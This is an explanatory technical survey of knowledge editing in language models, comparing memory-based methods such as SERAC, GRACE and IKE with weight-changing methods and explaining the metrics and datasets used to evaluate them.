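# Correcting single facts in language models: external memory versus changing the weights

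## What it means to correct one fact, and how success is measured

Knowledge editing, also called model editing, means changing a language model's answer about a particular fact without retraining the whole model. A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its knowledge of the world comes from its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. Some of its answers become outdated as the world changes after training, and others were wrong from the start. Retraining a large model to correct one answer is very expensive, and a little extra training on the corrected answer can change other answers that were right. Salehoof, Ramezani and colleagues (2025), in *A Dual-Axis Taxonomy of Knowledge Editing for LLMs*, trace the problem back to work by Sinitsin and colleagues in 2020.

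The methods proposed since then differ most in where they keep the correction. A memory-based method stores it outside the model's weights and supplies it when a relevant question arrives. A parameter-update method changes the weights so that the model gives the new answer without outside help. Comparing them requires defining what an edit is and what makes one successful.

### Facts, edits and edit scope

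Researchers usually write a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object, for example (the UK, prime minister, Theresa May). An edit replaces the object, which *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) writes as $(s, r, o \to o^*)$. Language models take text rather than triples, so someone has to turn the subject and relation into a prompt, either a question or an unfinished sentence, which can be worded in many ways. An editing method therefore receives a pair $(x_e, y_e)$ of one such prompt and the new answer.

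*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the method MEND, uses the example pair $x_e$ = "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" and $y_e$ = "Boris Johnson". A model trained in 2019 might still favor Theresa May. Johnson left office in 2022, but the example still works because the new answer doesn't have to be true. Many test edits are false on purpose. One edit in the paper changes Ursula K. Le Guin's birthplace from Berkeley to Addis Ababa, to test whether a method can change a birthplace at all. In an informal check, Mitchell and colleagues also used MEND to correct real errors and found that it worked reliably.

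An edit ought to change more answers than the one to $x_e$. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, which introduced the method SERAC, define the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose true answer the edit affects. Some questions sit well inside or well outside that boundary, and others sit close to it:

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the scope | "Who is the UK PM?" (now Boris Johnson) | "True or false: Theresa May is the UK PM" (now false) |
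| Outside the scope | "What sports team does Messi play for?" (no change) | "Who is the prime minister of India?" (no change) |

The hard questions are those inside the edit's scope where answering takes a step of reasoning from the edit, and those outside it that look almost like the edited question but are unrelated to the edit.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, put the goal in one formula. Write $f_\theta$ for the base model with weights $\theta$, $f_{\theta_e}$ for the edited model, $I$ for the inputs inside the scope and $O$ for those outside it:

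$$f_{\theta_e}(x) = y_e \ \text{ for every } x \in I, \qquad f_{\theta_e}(x) = f_\theta(x) \ \text{ for every } x \in O$$

With a memory-based method, the weights don't change, and $f_{\theta_e}$ stands for the model together with its memory. Read literally, the first half of the formula holds only for paraphrases, because the right answer to the true-or-false question is "false", not "Boris Johnson". Salehoof and colleagues make the formula consistent by limiting the scope to the edited question and its paraphrases. But the true-or-false question then falls outside the scope, where the model's answers must not change, so a model that still called Theresa May the prime minister there would count as correct. The wider definition from the SERAC paper avoids this problem, but it requires a separate right answer for every question in the scope.

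### Four measures

Four measures cover these cases, each an average over test questions. The symbol $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise, and $\operatorname{argmax}_y$ gives the answer with the highest probability under the edited model. The formulas follow Yao and colleagues, with slightly simpler notation.

**Reliability** is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the edited question itself, here "Who is the prime minister of the UK?":

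$$\mathbb{E}_{(x_e, y_e)}\ \mathbb{1}\{\operatorname{argmax}_y f_{\theta_e}(y \mid x_e) = y_e\}$$

**Generality** is how often it gives the new answer to paraphrases, which make up the set $N(x_e, y_e)$. The test question is "Who is the UK PM?":

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x', y') \sim N(x_e, y_e)}\ \mathbb{1}\{\operatorname{argmax}_y f_{\theta_e}(y \mid x') = y'\}$$

Even before editing, a language model can give different answers to the same question when it is worded differently. T5-small, a small Google model that Mitchell and colleagues used for demonstrations, output "Narendra Modi" for "Who is the prime minister of India?" but "Satya Pal Malik" for "Who is India's PM?". Correcting the answer to one wording therefore may not correct the answers to others.

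**Locality** is how often answers to questions outside the scope stay as they were. The test question is "What sports team does Messi play for?":

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim O(x_e, y_e)}\ \mathbb{1}\{f_{\theta_e}(x) = f_\theta(x)\}$$

An edit scores well on locality if it leaves the model's unrelated answers unchanged, whether or not they are correct. For example, the same T5-small named Messi's club as "Barcelona B" before editing, and an edit about the prime minister with perfect locality would preserve that mistake.

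**Portability** is how often the model answers correctly when the answer must be inferred from the edited fact. Mitchell and colleagues gave a test question for this, "Is Boris Johnson a private citizen?", as something that the datasets of the time failed to check. With $P(x_e, y_e)$ for the set of such questions, each with its own answer $y'$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x', y') \sim P(x_e, y_e)}\ \mathbb{1}\{\operatorname{argmax}_y f_{\theta_e}(y \mid x') = y'\}$$

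Yao and colleagues introduced portability as a score and built three kinds of question to measure it. The first replaces the subject with an alias, such as "PR domain containing 16" for the gene PRDM16. The second reverses the relation, so after an edit that makes Babur the father of Nebaioth, the model is asked who Babur's son is. The third adds a reasoning step. If an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, the model should say he studied in Ann Arbor, not Dublin. Alias questions need very little inference and could equally be counted under generality, but *EAMET* (2025) also counts them under portability, so an average portability score can combine questions that test quite different abilities.

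A one-hop question can fail because the edit didn't carry over or because the model never learned where the University of Michigan is. Yao and colleagues tried to rule out the second cause by dropping questions whose linking fact the base model lacked. But their check only required the right answer to be among the model's ten likeliest, so some failures on their test may still come from shaky knowledge rather than the edit.

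None of the four formulas specifies how the tester obtains the answer. The tester can use free generation, in which the model writes the whole answer, predicting each token from those it has already written, or teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the correct preceding tokens and scores the model's prediction of each next one.

### One idea under several names

Names vary from paper to paper:

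| Measure | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|
| Reliability | efficacy, accuracy, edit success (in part) |
| Generality | generalization, paraphrase score, edit success (in part) |
| Locality | specificity, neighborhood score; its loss is drawdown |
| Portability | robust generalization; hard in-scope questions overlap with it |

Papers can also calculate a metric of the same name differently, which causes more trouble than the differences in naming. In the MEND paper, "edit success" is the average accuracy over the edited question and its paraphrases, so it combines reliability and generality. With one paraphrase per edit, a score of 0.90 could mean 0.90 on both, or 1.00 on the edited question and 0.80 on the paraphrase. In the SERAC paper, edit success covers all test questions within the edit's scope, including entailed ones in the harder test set, so it also measures some portability.

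The definition of drawdown changed between the same two papers. In 2021 it was the drop in accuracy on other questions or, for free text, the rise in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text). In 2022 it became the share of out-of-scope answers that changed, which is one minus locality. An edit that turns one wrong answer into another wrong answer raises only the 2022 figure, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that the two figures aren't comparable.

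Specificity scores can mislead in a similar way. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the method ROME, reports specificity on one dataset as the edited model's accuracy on an unrelated fact. The base model, OpenAI's GPT-2 XL, scored 24.2% before any edit. An edited model with a specificity of 24% has therefore lost almost no accuracy, whereas a locality of 24%, as defined above, would mean the edit had done serious damage.

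*VLKEB* (2024) also uses the four names for models that take images as well as text, and it tests generality on both kinds of input.

### Two families, and the methods near the border

Memory-based methods include SERAC, which keeps edits in a list and passes matching questions to a small second model, and IKE, which puts the edit and some worked examples into the prompt. Parameter-update methods include ordinary fine-tuning (further training on the new answer), ROME, which computes a change to one layer's weights directly, and KE and MEND, which train a second network to produce the change. Yao et al. and Salehoof et al. also divide methods into those that preserve the model's parameters and those that modify them.

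Some methods freeze the original weights and add new trainable ones beside them. T-Patcher adds one neuron to the last layer for each mistake. WISE trains a copy of part of one layer and routes each question to the copy or to the original. MELO adds small trainable modules that it switches on when a question resembles a past edit. The surveys label such designs differently ("additional parameters" in Yao and colleagues, "neuron-augmented" in Salehoof and colleagues, "extension-based" in Wang and colleagues), but all three group them with external storage. That seems right for WISE and MELO, since the edit lives outside the base model's weights and deleting the added part restores the old model exactly. Like fine-tuning, however, they store the correction as trained numbers, so each edit requires optimization and nobody can read the new fact in the memory as a sentence.

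### Testing one edit at a time

Most published scores come from single editing, which Yao and colleagues describe as the default procedure:

1. Start from the untouched base model, with an empty memory if the method uses one.
2. Apply one edit.
3. Immediately ask the edited question, its paraphrases and the questions for locality and, where the dataset has them, portability.
4. Restore the original weights, or empty the memory.
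5. Go on to the next edit, and average the scores at the end.

Sequential editing leaves out step 4. Edits pile up, and the tester goes back to early ones after making later ones. (Batch editing, a separate test, applies many edits at once.) Wang and colleagues propose a score for sequential editing called retainability, the average change in accuracy from one edit to the next. With $A_i$ for the accuracy after $i$ edits out of $n$, the intermediate terms cancel:

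$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(A_{i+1} - A_i) = \frac{A_n - A_1}{n-1}$$

Retainability therefore uses only the first and last accuracy scores, and over a long run of edits it makes a large loss look small. A model that falls from perfect accuracy to zero over 1,001 edits gets a retainability of −0.001. Accuracy on the early edits, measured after the last one, is more informative.

Both families of methods have an easier task when they make only one edit. A memory with one entry can't return the wrong correction; at most, the method has to decide whether that entry applies to the question. A parameter-update method has changed the original weights only once, so no earlier edit can interfere and no damage has built up. A single-editing score is therefore closer to a best case than to a forecast for a model that receives corrections every week.

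### zsRE and CounterFact

Most test edits come from two datasets, zsRE and CounterFact, and *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) still uses both. The zsRE record below comes from the MEND paper, and the CounterFact record comes from *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025).

| | zsRE | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
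| Edit | "Which continent is Mount Andrews on?" → South America | "Selma Kurz was employed in" → London (before: Vienna) |
| Paraphrase | "In which continent is Mount Andrews located?" | "Selma Kurz took up work in" |
| Locality | "To which fictional work does Dennis Rickman belong in?" (EastEnders) | "Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz worked in the city of" (Vienna) |

zsRE, short for zero-shot relation extraction, began in 2017 as a question-answering dataset by Levy and colleagues, and De Cao and colleagues later adapted it for editing. Its paraphrases come from back-translation: software translates a question into another language and back again, which often changes only a few words. The new answers are top guesses of another language model, filtered by hand. Locality questions are random picks, either from zsRE itself or from Natural Questions, a separate question-answering dataset.

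Meng and colleagues considered this too easy, citing Hase and colleagues' observation that the model often already gave the answers used in standard tests a fair chance. For CounterFact, they gathered 21,919 false statements that initially score low compared with the true ones. Each record has two paraphrase prompts and ten "neighborhood" prompts to test locality.

CounterFact also scores edits differently. An edit succeeds when the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one, $P(o^*) > P(o)$, and a neighborhood prompt passes when the old object remains more probable. If an edit replaces Vienna with London, the model passes when London is more probable than Vienna, even if it would write "Paris". This makes the efficacy test easier to pass than the reliability formula. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL already gave the new, false object the higher probability in 22.2% of cases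 and passed 78.1% of the neighborhood prompts.

The neighborhood prompts make the locality test harder. Each one keeps the relation and the old object of the edit and changes only the subject. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023) gives the example that the Louvre should still be in Paris after an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. Meng and colleagues chose such subjects because the model represents them in much the same way as the edited one, so an imprecise change to the weights is likely to affect them too. A random question about a soap-opera character will rarely reveal that damage. Their results on GPT-2 XL support this, since specificity on zsRE stayed between 23% and 25% across the editing methods they ran, while the neighborhood score on CounterFact ranged from 5.5% to 75.4%.

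*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) introduces a still harder version, CounterFact+, which places the edit in front of the neighborhood prompt, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Louvre is in". For a parameter-update method, the added sentence is an extra push toward the wrong answer. A method like IKE, which works by putting the edit into the prompt, creates much the same situation every time it answers a question.

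## Storing the edit in an external memory: SERAC

SERAC (semi-parametric editing with a retrieval-augmented counterfactual model) leaves the base model unchanged and decides for each question whether to use it. The method adds a cache, a scope classifier and a counterfactual model. The cache lists the edits in plain text. The scope classifier $g$ is a small network that estimates the probability that a question falls within an edit's scope. The counterfactual model $h$ is a second language model, usually small, that answers a question as if a given edit were true.

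Each entry in the cache, written $z_e$, joins an edited question to its new answer, as in "Who is the prime minister of the UK? Boris Johnson". The user makes an edit by adding an entry and can undo it by deleting that entry. Mitchell and colleagues treat the base model as a black box, so SERAC needs the base model's answers and tokenizer but not its weights.

### One question's route

Suppose the cache holds $k$ edits and a question $x$ arrives.

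1. The classifier scores the question against each edit, giving numbers $g(z_e^i, x)$ between 0 and 1.
2. SERAC picks the edit with the highest score, $i^* = \operatorname{argmax}_i g(z_e^i, x)$.
3. If that score is below 0.5, the base model answers the question and sees no edit.
4. If the score is 0.5 or more, the counterfactual model receives the chosen edit and the question together and writes the answer.

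With $f_\theta$ for the base model and $\tilde f$ for the whole system, the rule is

$$\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases} f_\theta(x) & \text{if } g(z_e^{i^*}, x) < 0.5 \\ h(z_e^{i^*}, x) & \text{if } g(z_e^{i^*}, x) \ge 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Take a cache with two edits, one making Boris Johnson the UK's prime minister and one moving Mount Andrews to South America. The scores here are invented:

| Question | UK edit | Mount Andrews edit | Source of the answer |
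|---|---|---|---|
| "Who is the UK PM?" | 0.96 | 0.01 | counterfactual model, with the UK edit |
| "What sports team does Messi play for?" | 0.02 | 0.01 | base model |
| "Who is the prime minister of India?" | 0.41 | 0.02 | base model |

SERAC answers the question about India correctly, but the question's score is only 0.09 below the cutoff. If the score had been 0.55, SERAC would have passed the question and the UK edit to the counterfactual model, which would probably have answered "Boris Johnson". Any score above the cutoff has the same effect, whether it is 0.51 or 0.99.

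In the original design, the base model never generates an in-scope answer. For question answering, Mitchell and colleagues used T5-large, with 770 million weights, as the base model and the much smaller T5-small as the counterfactual model. Because the two models are separate, one trained editor can work with several base models. When the researchers attached the same editor to T5 models of different sizes, its scores barely changed. But SERAC can't use facts stored in the base model to answer in-scope questions. "How old is the UK prime minister?" is in scope for the UK edit, so T5-small would have to supply Johnson's age.

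A later variant of SERAC, included in *Knowledge Editing on Black-box Large Language Models* (2024), avoids this by using ChatGPT as both the base model and the counterfactual model. The classifier still decides whether an input is in scope, and if it is, ChatGPT receives the edit along with the input.

SERAC passes only one edit to the counterfactual model for each question. Mitchell and colleagues chose this to keep edits from interfering with each other, but *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that it also prevents SERAC from combining them. For example, if one edit changes who the UK prime minister is and another changes that person's birthplace, answering "Where was the UK prime minister born?" requires both.

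### Training the two networks

SERAC must be trained on a set of example edits before it can make its first edit. Each example pairs an edit $z_e$ with an in-scope question $x_{in}$, its correct answer $y_{in}$, and an out-of-scope question $x_{out}$. The two networks train separately.

The classifier learns to give in-scope questions a score near 1 and out-of-scope questions a score near 0. With $\phi$ for its weights, the loss is the average

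$$\ell(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log g_\phi(z_e, x_{in}) + \log\big(1 - g_\phi(z_e, x_{out})\big)\big]$$

A score of 0.9 for a real paraphrase adds about 0.11 to the loss, and a score of 0.1 adds 2.3, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most.

The counterfactual model, with weights $\psi$, learns to make the correct in-scope answer likely when it sees the edit and the question:

$$\ell(\psi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\psi(y_{in} \mid z_e, x_{in})\big]$$

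The second loss contains no $x_{out}$, so the counterfactual model is never trained on questions unrelated to the edit it is given, and it answers them poorly. When Mitchell and colleagues gave it out-of-scope questions directly, it answered 12.3% of the easy ones and 4.2% of the hard ones correctly. T5-small's limited knowledge accounts for some of the errors, but whatever the cause, the system depends on the classifier to keep such questions away from the counterfactual model.

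Mitchell and colleagues built the classifier in two ways. The cheaper version turns the edit and the question separately into embeddings, vectors of fixed length $u(z_e)$ and $v(x)$, and treats the negative squared distance between them as the logarithm of the score:

$$g(z_e, x) = \exp\!\big(-\lVert u(z_e) - v(x)\rVert^2\big)$$

Under this formula, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a squared distance of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Each edit therefore has a ball of radius about 0.83 around it, and training arranges the space so that paraphrases fall inside the ball and other questions fall outside. The cross-attention version needs more computation. It puts the edit and the question through the network together, so it can compare them word by word, but it must repeat this for every edit in the cache.

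### The 2022 experiments

The main experiments applied multiple edits at once instead of one. In the question-answering tests, Mitchell and colleagues put ten edits into the cache before asking questions, which gave the classifier ten chances to match a question to the wrong edit.

The QA test used zsRE with its usual paraphrases and random unrelated questions. QA-hard kept the same edits but added true-or-false questions and questions that follow logically from an edit, such as "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" The researchers chose its hard out-of-scope questions by ranking other questions by similarity to the edited one and drawing from ranks 51 to 100. They skipped the 50 closest to avoid accidental paraphrases, but this probably also removed some of the hardest near misses.

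Edit success should be high and drawdown (changed out-of-scope answers) low:

| Method | QA: edit success | QA: drawdown | QA-hard: edit success | QA-hard: drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.572 | 0.054 | 0.321 | 0.109 |
| MEND | 0.823 | 0.187 | 0.478 | 0.255 |
| Lookup cache | 0.944 | 0.051 | 0.515 | 0.132 |
| Retrieve and prompt | 0.487 | 0.030 | 0.278 | 0.027 |
| SERAC | 0.986 | 0.009 | 0.913 | 0.028 |

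SERAC does only slightly better than the lookup cache, a much simpler memory, on plain paraphrases, but it does much better on QA-hard, where the right answer often differs from the one in the edit.

SERAC also worked on two tasks beyond question answering. In a fact-checking test, the edits were sentences of new evidence, and the model had to judge related claims. SERAC reached an edit success of 0.877, while the other methods scored between 0.565 and 0.627, close to guessing. In the other test, the edits were instructions such as "Topic: bananas Sentiment: negative", which changed a small chatbot's opinions. SERAC's edit success was 0.991, with no measurable effect on other topics. Fine-tuning and the lookup cache don't work for this task because such an edit contains no answer to train on or store.

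"Retrieve and prompt" tests whether SERAC needs a second language model. It keeps SERAC's classifier, but when an edit is relevant, the base model gets the edit in its prompt and writes the answer itself. Edit success fell by half on QA and by more than two thirds on QA-hard. The classifier was identical, so the loss must have occurred after retrieval. T5-large often had the right answer in its input but gave a different one. Mitchell and colleagues cite earlier findings that models sometimes ignored retrieved text. This T5-large had also learned to answer questions from memory, with no accompanying passage, which probably contributed to the problem.

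Newer models behave differently when retrieved edits are placed in their prompts. Chen and colleagues tested FLAN-T5-XL, a T5 model with instruction tuning (further training on tasks phrased as written instructions). It answered 98.4% of in-scope questions correctly but kept only 24.5% of its out-of-scope answers. It used the supplied text even when the text was irrelevant. This result weakens the 2022 case for a separate counterfactual model, but makes it even more important to decide which questions an edit applies to.

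### Why scope is the weak part

Because SERAC's two networks do separate jobs, Mitchell and colleagues could measure how often each one failed. On QA-hard they found:

| Questions | Classifier accuracy | Counterfactual model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| In scope, easy | 0.985 | 0.996 |
| In scope, hard | 0.855 | 0.987 |
| Out of scope, easy | 0.996 | 0.123 |
| Out of scope, hard | 0.967 | 0.042 |

The classifier misjudged about one in seven hard in-scope questions, while the counterfactual model got about one in 77 wrong. On fact-checking, the classifier did worst on hard out-of-scope claims, with an accuracy of 0.706.

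Cross-attention reduces these errors. On QA-hard it raised edit success from 0.921 to 0.983 and cut drawdown from 0.029 to 0.009. (The embedding version's 0.921 is slightly higher than the 0.913 in the main results.) On fact-checking, drawdown fell from 0.247 to 0.074. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a single vector may not reliably separate sentences with different numbers, such as 105,000 and 111,000 coronavirus deaths. Replacing the classifier's underlying network with a larger one made little difference.

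These figures come from test questions built in the same way as the training questions. Chen and colleagues trained SERAC on zsRE and then tested it on CounterFact, with 1,024 edits made one after another. Edit success was 96.9%, but only 51.4% of out-of-scope answers stayed the same. SERAC preserved 89.3% of answers to out-of-scope questions about a different but similar subject, but only 33.1% when the question asked for a different fact about the same subject. For example, an edit naming the US president shouldn't affect the answer to where the president lives. The classifier had apparently learned to match the subject and give too little weight to the relation. Adding similar but unrelated questions to its training raised the same-subject figure from 33.1% to 63.4%.

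Chen and colleagues also turned 512 edits into questions of the form "Is it true that ...?", and SERAC got every one wrong, which you wouldn't expect from the error table. After the UK edit, it answered "Is it true that Boris Johnson is the Prime Minister of the UK?" with "Boris Johnson". They attribute the failure to the counterfactual model, which they consider too small and too closely fitted to its training data. The true-or-false questions in QA-hard opened with phrases like "True or false", so the counterfactual model's 0.987 may hold only for wordings close to those it was trained on.

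SERAC's training data can matter as much as its design. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing*, trained SERAC on UniEdit, a large dataset of facts from many fields, and tested it on several other datasets. With the language model Qwen3-8B, its generality on CounterFact was 41.6%, which rose to 76.0% after they added a small amount of training data. With the older model GPT-J, generality on CounterFact was 43.9%, whereas Yao and colleagues had measured 99.4% in single editing. Training data is the most likely reason for much of this gap, though the two teams' implementations may also differ in other ways. A high SERAC score is therefore weak evidence of how well it will handle edits unlike those in its training set.

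### Memories that match hidden states

Some memory-based methods avoid this training by using the base model's hidden states, which are lists of numbers that each layer computes from the prompt and passes to the next layer. Prompts with similar meanings often produce similar hidden states, so a method can store the hidden state of the edited question and check whether a new question's hidden state is close to it.

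The lookup cache in the 2022 comparison averages the final hidden states of the edited question and stores the result with the new answer. If a later question's average falls within a fixed distance $\delta$ of the stored one, the cache returns the stored answer word for word. Otherwise the base model answers. Mitchell and colleagues set $\delta$ to 2.75 for question answering. The cache's edit success fell from 0.944 on zsRE's lightly reworded paraphrases to 0.515 on QA-hard. It can't answer a true-or-false question correctly if it can only repeat "Boris Johnson", which helps to explain the drop.

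GRACE, from Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, stores a replacement hidden state rather than an answer. It attaches a table, called a codebook, to one layer of the model. Each entry has a key $k_i$ (the hidden state that the edited prompt produces just before that layer), a value $v_i$ and a radius $\epsilon_i$. With $a^{l-1}$ for the hidden state entering layer $l$, $F^l$ for the layer's normal calculation, $d$ for distance and $i^*$ for the nearest key, the output is

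$$a^l = \begin{cases} v_{i^*} & \text{if } d(a^{l-1}, k_{i^*}) < \epsilon_{i^*} \\ F^l(a^{l-1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The value starts out random. GRACE then adjusts it over 100 steps of gradient descent, with the model's weights frozen, until the later layers turn it into the new answer. In models like GPT, the value replaces only the last prompt token's hidden state.

If a new edit's key is close to an existing one, GRACE compares their answers. If the answers match, it widens the existing entry's radius to cover both prompts. If they differ, it adds a new entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the keys.

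GRACE needs only the edit itself, whereas SERAC also needs a training set of edits, but GRACE handles paraphrases poorly. In *Navigating the Dual Facets*, Lin, Beigi and colleagues (2024) made 100 zsRE edits to Meta's open model LLaMA-2-7B. GRACE scored 99.8% on the edited questions and 30.2% on a rewording of each. For example, a model edited to answer "Who is the CEO of Apple?" could fail on "Who leads Apple as CEO?" The scores were the same when the researchers tested only the newest edit, so forgetting wasn't the cause.

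In the 2025 tests by Chen and colleagues, GRACE's generality on Qwen3-8B was almost the same as the unedited model's, at 2.29% against 2.30% on CounterFact and 38.01% against 38.03% on zsRE. Most paraphrases apparently fell outside the radius, so the base model answered them as before.

A larger radius catches more paraphrases, but it also catches questions that have nothing to do with the edit. Lin and colleagues varied it and tested the model on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions:

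| Radius | Generality (%) | CommonsenseQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.2 | 44.1 |
| 5 | 45.0 | 44.1 |
| 10 | 52.1 | 39.7 |
| 20 | 97.3 | 12.1 |

At a radius of 20, the model could also no longer write any working code on their test. No setting in the table gives good generality without damaging the model.

Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, trace the problem to hidden states that reflect a prompt's wording as well as its meaning. For an edit to "The twin city of Pittsburgh is", the unrelated prompt "The twin city of Portsmouth is" is often closer than the paraphrase "Pittsburgh is a twin city of". They compared one paraphrase and one irrelevant prompt for each of 500 CounterFact edits, using hidden states from the second layer. The irrelevant prompt was closer in 46% of cases for T5-small, 10% for GPT-2 XL and 11% for Llama-2-7b. Even a 10%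 rate matters, because an edit's radius has to exclude every irrelevant prompt, so the closest one limits how large the radius can be.

The results vary by model and dataset. In the same paper, GRACE answered 99.3% of zsRE paraphrases on T5-small but only 1.0% on GPT-2 XL. On T5-small, it also changed 27% of unrelated answers. Hartvigsen and colleagues, who also used T5 on zsRE, found that GRACE could handle rewordings it hadn't seen. However, they had already entered other rewordings of the same questions as edits, so the codebook held several versions of each.

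Radii are also hard to compare between papers. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) starts GRACE with a radius of 1, the same as Lin and colleagues' smallest radius, but it measures cosine distance. Cosine distance depends on the angle between two vectors rather than on how far apart they are. By the usual definition, a cosine distance of 1 means a right angle, so that radius could cover half of the space.

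Rizwan and colleagues propose a fix called PENME, which passes hidden states through a small extra network before comparing them. The network is trained to move paraphrases closer to their edit and irrelevant prompts farther away. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-2-7b, PENME answered 90.6% of paraphrases correctly and preserved 86.9% of unrelated answers, compared with 0.2% and 99.7% for GRACE. With a network trained beforehand on other edits, it still answered 81.8% of paraphrases correctly. But PENME must be trained on paraphrases and near misses, much the same data that SERAC's classifier requires. SERAC's advantage on paraphrases therefore probably comes more from training the comparison than from storing edits as text. Its embedding classifier also matches prompts that fall within some distance of an edit, but it measures that distance in a space trained for the purpose.

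## Putting the corrected fact in the prompt: IKE and its successors

The simplest memory-based edit is a sentence placed before the question: "The prime minister of the UK is Boris Johnson. Who is the UK PM?" The base model then answers without any training or a second model. In *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, using 2,000 CounterFact edits. GPT-J gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 99.7% of the edited prompts and 91.0% of the paraphrases.

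But its neighborhood score fell from 83.2% to 37.9%. After reading that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the model tends to put the Louvre in Rome too. Newer models do the same. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (Youssef, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2026) reports that the plain fact lowered the neighborhood score of Llama 3 8B from 89.4% to 49.4%, and that of Qwen2.5-14B from 87.8% to 38.6%. It did almost no harm on zsRE, where the unrelated questions are picked at random. Plain fact prompting therefore fails mainly on questions that resemble the edited one.

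Zheng and colleagues proposed IKE (in-context knowledge editing), which adds worked examples to the prompt to show the model when to use a new fact and when to ignore it.

### What an IKE prompt contains

Each demonstration, or worked example, consists of a fact labeled "New Fact" and then a prompt labeled "Prompt" with its answer. The prompt in a copy demonstration repeats the wording of the new fact, and the prompt in an update demonstration rewords it. The prompt in a retain demonstration is about something else, and its answer is the same as before the edit.

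A shortened IKE prompt for the UK edit could contain the following lines. The examples are invented, and the new facts in the demonstrations are false on purpose, as in CounterFact:

| Line | New Fact | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | The prime minister of Canada is Jacinda Ardern | The prime minister of Canada is | Jacinda Ardern |
| Update | The prime minister of Spain is Angela Merkel | Spain's government is led by | Angela Merkel |
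| Retain | The prime minister of Japan is Emmanuel Macron | The prime minister of India is | Narendra Modi |
| Test question | The prime minister of the UK is Boris Johnson | The UK PM is | (the model continues from here) |

The demonstrations are about other countries because their job is to teach the pattern, not the fact. IKE takes them from an edit training set, so it needs such a set even though it trains nothing. Zheng and colleagues used the 19,919 CounterFact records left over after setting aside the 2,000 test edits. They built each prompt as follows:

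1. A small sentence encoder turns the edit (its prompt, old answer and new answer) into a vector, and does the same for every record in the training set.
2. IKE picks the 32 records whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the edit's vector. For models that can read only 1,024 tokens at once, it picks 16.
3. It puts the least similar record first and the most similar last, next to the question: $\cos(c_1, f) < \cos(c_2, f) < \dots < \cos(c_k, f)$.
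4. It writes the records as copy, update and retain demonstrations in the ratio 1:3:4 and spreads the three kinds evenly through the prompt. With 32 demonstrations, that makes 4, 12 and 16.

Write $f$ for the new fact, $C$ for the demonstrations and $\theta$ for the base model's weights. The two families of methods then get their answers from different quantities:

$$\text{parameter update: } P_{\theta + \Delta\theta}(y \mid x) \qquad\qquad \text{IKE: } P_{\theta}(y \mid x, f, C)$$

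A parameter-update method computes $\Delta\theta$ once, and afterwards the model needs only the question $x$ as input. IKE leaves $\theta$ unchanged, but every prompt must include $f$ and $C$ along with the question. Removing them from the prompt undoes the edit. For a question inside the edit scope, $P_\theta(y^* \mid x, f, C)$ should be high for the new answer $y^*$. For a question outside it, $P_\theta(y \mid x, f, C)$ should stay close to the base model's own prediction, $P_\theta(y \mid x)$. The retain demonstrations encourage this second condition, but nothing in the method enforces it.

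Because the edit is text, a prompt can also hold several dated versions of one fact. Zheng and colleagues added facts in chronological order, such as who was US president in 2010, 2017 and 2021, then asked the model about the oldest. The oldest answer still had 88.0% of its initial probability.

### Which demonstrations matter

Zheng and colleagues removed or changed parts of the prompt one at a time, again with GPT-J on CounterFact. Efficacy stayed at 99.6% or higher throughout, so only the other two scores tell the variants apart:

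| Prompt | Paraphrase score (%) | Neighborhood score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New fact only | 91.0 | 37.9 |
| Full IKE, 32 demonstrations | 95.2 | 77.0 |
| 16 demonstrations | 91.7 | 73.6 |
| 4 demonstrations | 83.5 | 67.5 |
| No copy demonstrations | 96.9 | 73.9 |
| No update demonstrations | 73.8 | 83.4 |
| No retain demonstrations | 99.8 | 11.5 |
| Randomly chosen demonstrations | 95.8 | 45.0 |
| Random order | 95.4 | 75.1 |

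Without retain demonstrations, the neighborhood score is far worse than with no demonstrations. Every remaining example gives the new object as the answer, so GPT-J gives it whatever the question. Without update demonstrations, GPT-J uses the new fact only when the wording matches closely, and it answers neighboring questions almost exactly as the unedited model does. Removing the copy demonstrations or changing the order of the demonstrations has little effect.

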